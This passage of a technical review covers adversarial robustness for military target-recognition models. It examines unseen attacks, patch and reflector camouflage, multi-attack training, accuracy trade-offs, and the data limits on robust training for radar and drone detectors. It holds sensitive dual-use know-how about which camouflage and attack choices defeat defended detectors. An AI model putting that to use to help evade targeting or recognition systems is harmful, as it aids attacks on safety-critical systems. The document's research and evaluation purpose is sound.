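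The gap widens with more pixels. Changing every pixel of a 128-by-128 radar image by 4 levels adds up to a total change of 65,536 levels. Turning a 10-by-10 patch from black to white adds up to only 25,500, but each pixel in the patch changes by over 60 times as much.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it can be impossible for a classifier to resist both faint noise across the whole input and a large change to one part of it. In their simplified task, each input has one strong feature, which usually indicates the right answer, and many weak ones, which each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature can ignore faint noise, but an attacker can flip its answer by changing that feature alone. A classifier that adds up the weak features is barely affected by a change to one of them, but a small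 shift in all of them reverses the sum. No classifier for this task can do better than a coin toss, averaged over the two attacks. They proved nearly the same result for faint noise combined with small rotations and shifts. Real images are far more complicated, so the proof shows that such a conflict can occur, but not how severe it is for pictures of tanks.

The radar experiments are also consistent with a mismatch between training and test attacks, since PGD training gave little protection against reflectors and reflector training weakened the network against PGD. The mismatch is also the more likely reason that PGD-trained networks failed against spectacle frames and stickers. Wu and colleagues considered whether attacks over the whole image are too hard to learn from, but the networks were much more robust to the pixel changes they had trained on.

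### Tests on attacks that training left out

To measure the mismatch, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet categories, each network against one kind of attack (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). They then scored networks on six attacks meant only for testing: large changes to a few pixels, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, fog, snow and a striped texture. The fog and snow count as attacks because the program adjusts them to cause errors. A score of 100 means a network does as well as one trained on that attack. The table shows the results for networks trained on faint noise.

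| Noise budget in training (levels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on faint noise | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small budget gave some protection against the other attacks, tripling the score on them. That score fell when the budget went above 8 levels, although the score on faint noise still rose between 8 and 16. A developer who tested only with PGD would pick the network trained at 16, which does worse than the one trained at 4 on both ordinary images and unfamiliar attacks.

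Networks trained with a limit on the square root of the summed squared changes did better, averaging up to 50.7 on the six attacks, though they gained little against fog. Networks trained with both kinds of limit averaged 50.9 but took twice as much computation to train. Networks tested on the same attack they were trained on all scored above 80, and often above 90. A method that uses no attacks, and instead mixes simple random alterations into the training images, raised an ordinary network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images.

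A larger test four years later, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), gave a similar result. It covered 16 defended models and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Defences had improved on average, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This measure is harsh, because a single very strong attack among the 180 decides it, but a real enemy also gets to choose the attack. Dai and colleagues distinguish developers who know every attack in advance, those who know some and those who know none. Military developers are mostly in the second group, because they can read about patches and reflectors but can't see what an enemy has designed in secret.

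Good results on simulated weather, such as fog, are also weak evidence of robustness to real weather. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark with 23 kinds of altered image, cites earlier evidence that robustness to simulated corruptions only weakly predicts robustness to natural changes, at least for networks trained from scratch.

### An opponent who moves last

Even a test with the right kind of attack overstates protection if someone computed the attack before the defence existed. Let θ stand for the weights of the new model and δ_old for a pattern that worked on the previous one. Then

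L(θ, x + δ_old, y) ≤ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y)

A test with last year's pattern measures the loss from one pattern in the permitted set S. An enemy with a copy of the new model could search S for the pattern that causes the highest loss. That loss is always at least as high as the loss from the old pattern, because the old pattern is also in S. If the developer trained on the old pattern, the gap is likely to be wider, because training directly lowered the loss on that pattern. For example, Hu and colleagues' cold patches hid more people from the retrained detector after the researchers recomputed the pattern against it.

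A new attack has to target the way each defence works. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, designed such attacks for ten defences that protect pedestrian detectors from patches. Some of the defences use a second network to find the patch. For these, they added that network's output to the quantity the attack minimises, which Van Etten had not tried on aerial images. Another defence looks for abrupt jumps between pixels, so they made the patch smoother. Some defences failed easily, including SAC, which marks the patch's pixels and blacks them out. PAD, the patch finder from the aerial tests, held up well.

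Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its large image-segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. Such protection is fragile, and Rice and colleagues note that many earlier defences worked only by obscuring their gradients and failed once attackers found a way around this. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

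Adversarial training can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on three kinds of attack on handwritten digits, and its first layer learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Changes that stayed under the threshold had no effect, so the gradient there was zero and PGD, which follows the gradient, missed larger changes that would have fooled the network. The network seemed to resist attacks that concentrate their changes, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that need only its answers. A sound test of a hardened target-recognition model therefore needs at least one attack that doesn't depend on gradients.

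### Training on several attacks at once

The usual response to unfamiliar attacks is to train on more kinds of attack. For every training image, Tramèr and Boneh compute one altered image per kind of attack, then update the weights in one of two ways. The "max" strategy trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, which suits an enemy who picks the most effective attack for each target. The "avg" strategy trains on all the altered images and lowers their average loss.

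They tested both strategies on CIFAR-10 with pairs of attacks. One attack in each pair was faint noise of up to 4 levels. The other was either a concentrated change, totaling up to 2,000 levels distributed over any pixels, or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels. The table shows the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under both attacks.

| Training | Noise and concentrated change | Noise and rotation |
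|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of both | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Worst of both | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2 | 71.0 |

The last row is the accuracy of the weaker of two specialist networks, each tested on its own attack. A network trained on both attacks came within about five points of that accuracy when tested on the pair, far closer than the specialists did. Across all their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh report that training on multiple attacks usually adds 5 to 10 points of error compared with a specialist. They state that they repeated the attacks from 20 random starts on CIFAR-10, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a competing study, seems mistaken in suggesting that such repeats might lower these accuracies.

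The networks trained on two attacks also classified 100% of their attacked training images correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they couldn't find features that withstand both attacks, which would make robust overfitting a greater risk.

Each added attack also increases the computing needed. Training on three kinds of ten-step attack takes about 31 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with 11 for one kind. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes two methods that keep computing close to that of training on one attack. One picks a single kind of attack at random for each training step, and the other more often picks the kinds the network resists least.

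An enemy can also combine attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a smaller rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the network had trained on both. Mixing noise with concentrated changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Vehicle crews routinely combine attacks, since a painted tank may also stand at an odd angle under a net.

### Retraining on 94 kinds of patch

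Zheng and colleagues used a wider variety of patches. Their Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset contains 94 patches, computed with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. They pasted each patch into 1,000 images, mostly onto people. The 11 detectors' mean AP for people was 92.7% on untouched images and 30.7% on images with patches meant to hide people. The best of nine defences, NutNet, raised the mean AP on patched images to 76.5%.

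They then retrained three defences, SAC, AD-YOLO and NAPGuard, on part of the dataset, leaving out the patches from two attack methods, a cloak and a T-shirt. NAPGuard is a separate patch detector. The table shows averages of their published AP figures, in percent, before and after retraining.

| Defence | Five attack methods used in retraining | Two attack methods left out |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 19.2 → 67.9 |
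| AD-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 13.2 → 29.9 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 51.2 → 72.0 |

Zheng and colleagues report a mean AP gain of 15.09 percentage points over the three defences and seven attack methods. SAC's AP against the cloak rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, which accounts for a fifth of the total gain. Without that result, the mean gain is 12.5 points.

The middle column probably shows how well a defence recognises patches it has already seen. The training part of the dataset holds 56,400 images, exactly 600 for each of the 94 patches, so the same patches probably appear in the test part on other people. The last column is the better test of new patterns. The gains there were larger because the defences started so low, but all three still did worse on the cloak and the T-shirt than on the familiar methods, and AD-YOLO missed most of the wearers.

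Retraining on too few kinds of patch can weaken a defence. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* repeats the experiment with Apricot, an older set of about 1,000 images and 60 patches. NAPGuard's AP against the cloak fell from 52.2% to 43.9%, whereas retraining on APDE raised it to 73.2%. The supplement also tests patches that make a detector report a person who isn't there. AD-YOLO made this problem slightly worse on five of six detectors, so a defence against patches that hide people may fail against patches that cause false detections.

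APDE provides little evidence about an enemy who responds to the retraining, because Zheng and colleagues computed its patches against the detectors rather than the retrained defences. It also contains no vehicles, although they plan to test attacks printed on cars.

### When a narrow defence is worth having

A defence against one kind of attack is useful if physical limits keep the enemy from using the others. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on road signs in *REAP* (2023). They digitally added patches to more than 14,000 signs in street photographs, matching each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. The attacker had full access to the detector but had to use the same patch on every sign of a given type. The researchers trained three detectors on patches computed with five-step PGD and placed at random positions. The table shows the percentage of signs that two of the detectors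 missed or misclassified after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 → 3.1 | 18.5 → 21.0 |
| 25 by 25 cm | 15.4 → 3.8 | 33.7 → 22.5 |
| Two of 25 by 51 cm | 50.0 → 13.9 | 72.8 → 57.7 |

Adversarial training removed nearly all of the damage from the small patch, but YOLOF still failed on more than half the signs with the two large ones, so the protection depends on the limit on patch size. On a simpler version of the benchmark, attacks on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN succeeded in 16.0% of cases when the attacker computed a separate small patch for each sign, compared with 5.1% for a shared patch. The third detector, DINO, failed on 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with the small one, which Hingun and colleagues attribute to overfitting to some patches. They call their results surprising and ask for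 further research before anyone relies on them.

A tank crew doesn't have to keep a patch small to avoid attention, as someone tampering with a road sign does, because people expect to see patterns on tanks. The limits on an attack have to come from other constraints, such as the camera's resolution, the hatches and sights that must stay uncovered, or the number of reflectors that fit on the hull. The developer also has to set the limit in training above what a crew can manage, as Peng and colleagues' tests with brighter reflectors showed.

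Within such limits, a weakness to other attacks may be acceptable. Training on reflectors made Peng and colleagues' network more vulnerable to PGD, but this matters only if the enemy can get into the radar's data stream. A narrow defence can also delay an enemy, who has to print and fit new film on every vehicle when the old pattern stops working. The delay is much shorter if the crew can defeat the new model by moving a few reflectors.

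## Loss of accuracy on ordinary images

A defence against patches or reflectors also changes how a model classifies unaltered vehicles, which are nearly all the vehicles in most places. PGD training lowered radar classifiers' clean accuracy on MSTAR by 1.6 to 11 percentage points, while the retrained infrared detectors lost no accuracy on their easy test images. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable.

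### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x_(d+1) ~ N(ηy, 1)

As in Tramèr and Boneh's task, the first feature, x₁, is strong but imperfect and the others are weak. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a small mean, ηy, and a standard deviation of 1. In a picture of a tank, x₁ might be the gun barrel, and the weak features might be thousands of faint differences between pixels.

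Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 around 0.03. The average has the wrong sign for about one input in 740, so a classifier that uses it is 99.9% accurate, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the first classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack moves x₁ only from 1 to 0.94, so the second classifier keeps its 95% accuracy.

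Classifiers that use both kinds of feature fall in between. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which x₁ and the weak features disagree. These make up 5% of inputs without an attack, when the weak features give the correct label, and 95% under attack, when x₁ does. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other label. By relying on x₁ when they disagree, it can therefore gain 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses.

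More training data would not remove this conflict between clean and robust accuracy. On this task, a linear classifier reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy with ordinary training, and 95% on both with adversarial training.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely helped identify the digit, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose usefulness fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most useful pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

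In MSTAR images, some of the weak features are in the grass around the vehicles. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on them, part of the measured loss of accuracy on ordinary images is harmless, because those features would not have helped at another site. Testing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images from a new location would show how large that part is.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

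Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across a nearby border into another label. The hypothetical classifier in the first section, with 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 50%.

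Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min_f E( L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(‖x′−x‖≤ε) L(f(x), f(x′)) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second measures how much the network's output on x differs from its output on the altered image x′. The search for x′ has to start slightly away from x, because the two outputs are identical at x and the gradient there is zero.

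The weight 1/λ sets the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attack. A weight near zero gives ordinary training, while a very large one favors a network that gives every image the same answer, which no attack can change. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a small network on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20-step PGD that could change each pixel by up to about 8/255.

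| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

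Training against larger perturbations can lower accuracy on ordinary images with almost no gain in robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a test of a method called ReBAT in which the perturbation budget was raised from 8/255 to 10/255 in the later part of training. Clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

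### Too little data, or a real conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues assume a task for which no classifier is both accurate and robust. For photographs, a classifier that is both seems to exist, since people easily recognise a tank through faint noise, so the loss of accuracy might come from too few training images or too small a network. Tsipras and colleagues reply that a network may still depend on fragile features even if better ones exist, and will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

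Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, cite examples in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data, and others in which the best possible classifier has both and the conflict appears only because data are limited. They also calculated exactly how adversarial training affects clean accuracy for linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of points. When data were scarce relative to the number of weights, training against attacks that could change each feature only by a limited amount lowered clean accuracy. With more data, a small limit raised clean accuracy and a larger one lowered it. Training against attacks limited by the sum of their squared changes never lowered it. Deep networks are far more complicated, but the result shows that the loss of accuracy depends on the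 attack as well as on the data.

If the loss of accuracy comes from too little training data, unlabelled images may help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a method where an ordinary model labels extra images and the robust network trains on them alongside the original ones. The ordinary model's labels help bring the robust network closer to ordinary accuracy, while the TRADES comparison between original and altered images keeps it robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack, lists *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) with 89.7% clean and 59.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES without extra data has 84.9% and 53.1%, on a slightly different network.

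The leaderboard also shows that larger networks can have higher clean and robust accuracy. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used a million synthetic images to train four networks of different sizes. Clean accuracy rose from 83.5% for the smallest network to 88.5% for the second largest, and robust accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.2%. The largest network did almost no better than the second largest.

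Larger networks and more images can therefore improve clean and robust accuracy at once, which supports the view that much of the loss is avoidable. A WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, reached 93.7% clean and 63.9% robust accuracy when adversarially trained with 10 million synthetic images. An ordinary network of the same design has 94.8% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points more. But the ordinary network was trained without synthetic images, which might have improved it too.

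### The gap on photograph benchmarks

Papers on robust models rarely state how accurate an ordinary model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy was than that of ordinary models. In the second row, the budget limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | Gap of the ten most robust to the best ordinary model |
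|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The fourth column is the fairest measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often learned from huge outside image collections. Even in that column, Bunzel had to compare 94 of the 184 matched models with an ordinary model of a related design. With exact matches only, the average gap ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The accuracies of the ordinary models also come from published papers and model collections, whose training recipes differ.

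The gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best clean accuracy of any model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. Bunzel's data end in 2024, but in April 2026 RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model was still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

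The loss of accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100. It has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images of each, and either difference could be the cause. Military recognition resembles CIFAR-100 in both respects when a model has to learn to distinguish many similar vehicles using few pictures of each.

### Errors of a different kind

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show where the new errors fall. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, looked for patterns in the errors of a small wheeled robot that follows a person. They distinguished transient errors, in which the network gets one input wrong but similar inputs right; conditional errors, which cluster in one kind of situation; and systematic errors, which affect every input.

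One network detected hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. It was trained with one-step attacks at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels.

| Training budget (levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Misread gestures in seven trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9 | 18 |

The 18 errors occurred in all seven trials, so Lechner and colleagues classed them as transient. The first loss of 5.6 points caused no additional misread gestures, partly because the team counted only errors that switched the robot on or off.

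The steep loss of accuracy at 2 levels is probably due partly to the setup. Lechner and colleagues had only 1,825 training images and retrained only the last few layers of an ordinary network. Kang and colleagues' ImageNet network lost far less accuracy at 4 levels.

A second network turned laser distance measurements into movements. Lechner and colleagues used a training method that guarantees the network will not choose to drive forward when an object is less than 20 centimetres away. The guarantee covers every input that meets this condition, rather than small changes to a particular input. With ordinary training, the network completed all seven test courses, but an attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. Networks trained on three increasingly strict versions of the rule completed five, four and none of the courses.

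These errors all occurred while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers. The first version failed when driving around boxes and through a narrow hallway, and the second failed on those courses and at a gate. A target detector trained never to miss a partly covered tank might similarly make errors on lorries under tarpaulins, though the robot experiment can't show that it would.

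*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, tested newer training methods on simulated driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The methods improved the tradeoff slightly, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by a factor of about ten.

### Ten thousand vehicles

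Losing a few points of accuracy matters more when targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, a drone's detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military targets and 9,900 are civilian.

| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets detected | 95% | 90% |
| Share of civilian vehicles reported as targets | 1% | 3% |
| Targets reported | 95 | 90 |
| Civilian vehicles reported | 99 | 297 |
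| Total alerts | 194 | 387 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 49% | 23% |

Over all 10,000 vehicles, accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 96.9%, but the number of civilian vehicles reported as targets triples. If an operator checks every alert and wrongly confirms one false alert in 20, about 15 civilian vehicles are confirmed as targets instead of five. The operator also has twice as many alerts to check, which leaves less time for each. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were targets, the share of correct alerts would fall only from 91% to 77%, so a test set with equal numbers of each vehicle type hides most of the problem.

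Requiring two detections in a row cuts the 297 false alarms to about nine if they are transient and independent from one frame to the next, though it also lowers the share of targets found from 90% to 81%. If the false alarms are conditional, the model makes the same mistake when it is shown the same lorry again, and all 297 remain.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images whether or not the enemy uses adversarial camouflage, but it improves detection only of vehicles that carry it. Suppose an adversarial pattern cuts the ordinary model's detection rate to 20% and the hardened model's to 70%. The hardened model then finds more targets only if more than nine of the 100 targets carry the pattern, and it still reports 198 more civilian vehicles as targets. A developer can raise the alert threshold to reduce that number, but the model will then miss more targets.

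## How much data robust training needs

The CIFAR-10 results with extra photographs suggest that more training images recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Robust accuracy depends on the amount of data even more than ordinary accuracy does, but developers can rarely get many pictures of an enemy's vehicles. With very few images, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training would.

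### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a task can need far more data for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. In their task, every example is a typical image for its label plus random noise:

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

The label y is +1 or −1, and θ is the typical image, whose d inputs are each about 1 in size. The noise σ can be as large as a fixed multiple of the fourth root of d.

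A single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new ones correctly. The classifier multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights. If an attacker may change each input by up to ε, the number of examples n that a robust classifier needs lies in this range:

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

The lower limit holds for every learning method. The proof leaves the constants c and c′ unspecified, and the upper limit applies only for ε up to ¼.

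A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 inputs. In an invented example, the typical image consists of values of +1 and −1, and each input has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier built from one example gives new images an average score of 16,384 in favour of the right label, with a standard deviation of about 3,300, so it almost never errs. An attacker who changes each input by 0.25 can lower the score by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 16,700, and about half the images then get the wrong label. Most of that sum is noise from the one example, which largely cancels out on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit every weight. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces the drop in score to about 8,800, and the classifier then gets nearly every attacked image right.

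Four images wouldn't be enough to train a model to recognise a real tank. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with image size. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 16 times as many inputs as one of 128 by 128 and needs about four times as many examples, if the noise is also twice as strong, as the theorem assumes. The formula can't forecast how many images a recognition model needs, because real vehicles look different from every side and so have no single typical image.

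The attack in the proof uses one pattern per label and requires no knowledge of the classifier, so at least in this task, keeping the model secret would not make up for too little training data.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on real photographs. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all its attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. Handwritten digits were easier because their pixels are almost all black or white, so a network can remove small changes by rounding each pixel. Radar images carry information in their shades of grey, which rounding would destroy.

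The data requirement can grow much faster than a square root. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task with many large inputs, each +1 or −1, and one tiny input. The label is an arbitrary function of the large inputs, and the sign of the tiny input always matches it. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny input alone and always be right. An attacker can erase that input with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each combination of large inputs separately. For a training set the size of MSTAR's, 3,671 images, the construction uses 18 large inputs, which gives 262,144 combinations. The training images cover at most 1.4% of these and the classifier has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.7%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

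Real vehicle types are not arbitrary functions of their features, and Prach and Lampert measured a milder effect on CIFAR-10. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, the guaranteed accuracy described earlier for randomized smoothing. Extra computing without extra data helped much less. Prach and Lampert used networks built to give such guarantees, not adversarial training, so the figure may not hold exactly for adversarially trained models.

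### Many images of few vehicles

Military datasets have less variety than their image counts suggest. Many of MSTAR's training images, for example, show the same vehicle as another image, turned by about one degree. SAMPLE, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, contains 1,345 measured radar images and matching simulated ones. It covers ten vehicle types, with 96 to 178 measured images of each, but every type is represented by a single vehicle.

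Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, tested how much this matters on the two MSTAR vehicle types with three serial numbers each. When they trained an ordinary network on one T-72 at a time, it recognised that tank in 93.4% of test images but the other two T-72s in only 71.6%. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. Vehicles of one type can differ in side skirts, fuel barrels and other equipment, so another hundred images of the same tank probably help less than a few images of a different tank of the same type.

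Developers can't easily collect the missing data. Camus and colleagues say that collecting and labelling enough radar images is impossible in a defence context, because the vehicles or the radar may not be available. An opponent can keep a new tank hidden in its hangar, and those who do obtain images may keep them secret or share them only with allies, as with the US Army's thermal database.

### When adversarial training does harm

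Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that the usual advice, to train on the expected attack at its expected strength, can lower robust accuracy when images are few and the attack is "directed". A directed attack concentrates its changes on the features that distinguish the object, for example by covering, blurring or darkening the object. A patch over a tank's turret would be another example.

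They first proved the effect for a linear classifier. Each input has one useful feature, which is r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, and d − 1 features of pure noise. The attack moves the useful feature by up to ε towards the other label. When there are fewer examples than noise features, a classifier can separate the training examples by their noise alone. Adversarial training then divides the weight between the useful feature and the noise in the ratio

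(r − 2ε) : 2γ

where γ measures how widely the noise separates the training examples. It is larger when there are fewer of them.

In one experiment, r is 12 and there are 50 examples with 1,000 features, so γ is about 4.4. Ordinary training (ε = 0) gives a ratio of 12 to 8.8. Training against an attack of size 4 reduces it to 4 to 8.8, so the classifier relies mostly on noise, which is useless for new inputs. Under an attack of size 4, the formula gives an error rate below 1% after ordinary training and about 18% after adversarial training. Similarly, a network that sees only a few photographs of a tank, always with the barrel covered, may learn to recognize them by their backgrounds.

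The same thing happened with real images. Clarysse and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 down to 500 training images, 50 per category, and let the attacker place a 2-by-2-pixel black square anywhere in the picture. They trained each of four networks with and without this attack. The table shows error rates in percent, first after ordinary training and then after adversarial training.

| Network | Wrong on unaltered images | Answer changes under attack | Wrong under attack |
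|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44 → 52 | 50 → 40 | 64 → 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45 → 53 | 47 → 45 | 62 → 68 |
| VGG11 | 40 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 55 → 63 |
| VGG16 | 41 → 50 | 48 → 42 | 60 → 65 |

Adversarial training made the networks' answers steadier, but it reduced their accuracy so much that they made more errors even under attack. The two-point rise in errors for ResNet34 could be chance, though errors rose for all four networks. Searching more thoroughly for the most harmful square during training made the result worse, whereas with faint noise a more thorough search usually helps.

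Their other main dataset consisted of birds pasted onto random backgrounds, to be sorted into waterbirds and landbirds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird but not the background. With 20 training images, the network misclassified 33.5% of attacked images after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, even though the researchers stopped both at their best point. Adversarial training did better than ordinary training only with more than about 200 images. Against motion blur, it did harm with 20 images but helped with 50.

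The third experiment is closer to the problem of serial numbers. Clarysse and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish two hand gestures, using 300 near-infrared images of ten people, and tested it on ten other people. The larger the black square they used in training, the more errors the classifier made under attack. A picture of its weights showed that adversarial training had shifted weight from the hand to the background.

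The number of images at which adversarial training starts to help rather than harm depends on the attack and the task. Developers with 24 photographs of each vehicle, as in the study of 15 military vehicle types described earlier, are in the range where Clarysse and colleagues found harm. The radar network that gained 41 points from training on reflectors had a few hundred images per type, which seems to have been enough for MSTAR's easy test. A shortage of data may also explain why adversarial fine-tuning failed on the small aerial dataset of Wang, Lau and colleagues, but they didn't investigate the cause.

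Adversarial training can help when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits when there were few training images, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's calculations for linear classifiers, described in the previous section, showed the opposite pattern. Both results concern accuracy without an attack after training against faint changes spread over the whole input, so they don't conflict with those of Clarysse and colleagues. Before adopting adversarial training on a small dataset, a developer can train one network with it and one without, then compare their accuracy under attack on a vehicle left out of training.

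### Unlabelled images, generated images and pre-trained networks

Unlabelled images are the cheapest extra data, and they improved the CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section. Prach and Lampert note that an ordinary network should label them fairly accurately as long as the images aren't adversarial. Surveillance footage from a war may not meet this condition, because it may contain camouflage and decoys.

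Rare targets are also hard to label automatically. If a developer used the ordinary detector's reports from the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles as labels, about half the new "target" images would show civilian vehicles. Keeping only the highest-confidence reports would remove many of these errors, but it would also favour the clear views that the detector already handles well. Clarysse and colleagues doubt that extra unlabelled data will help at all against directed attacks, because such attacks weaken every feature that identifies the object, but they left testing this to future work.

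Training on generated images produced the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, including the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but it took a great deal of computing. Prach and Lampert also found that certified accuracy kept rising as they added generated images. But image generators must learn from real images, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each category. A generator trained on 24 photographs of a tank can vary the background and the light, but it has no information about the sides that nobody photographed.

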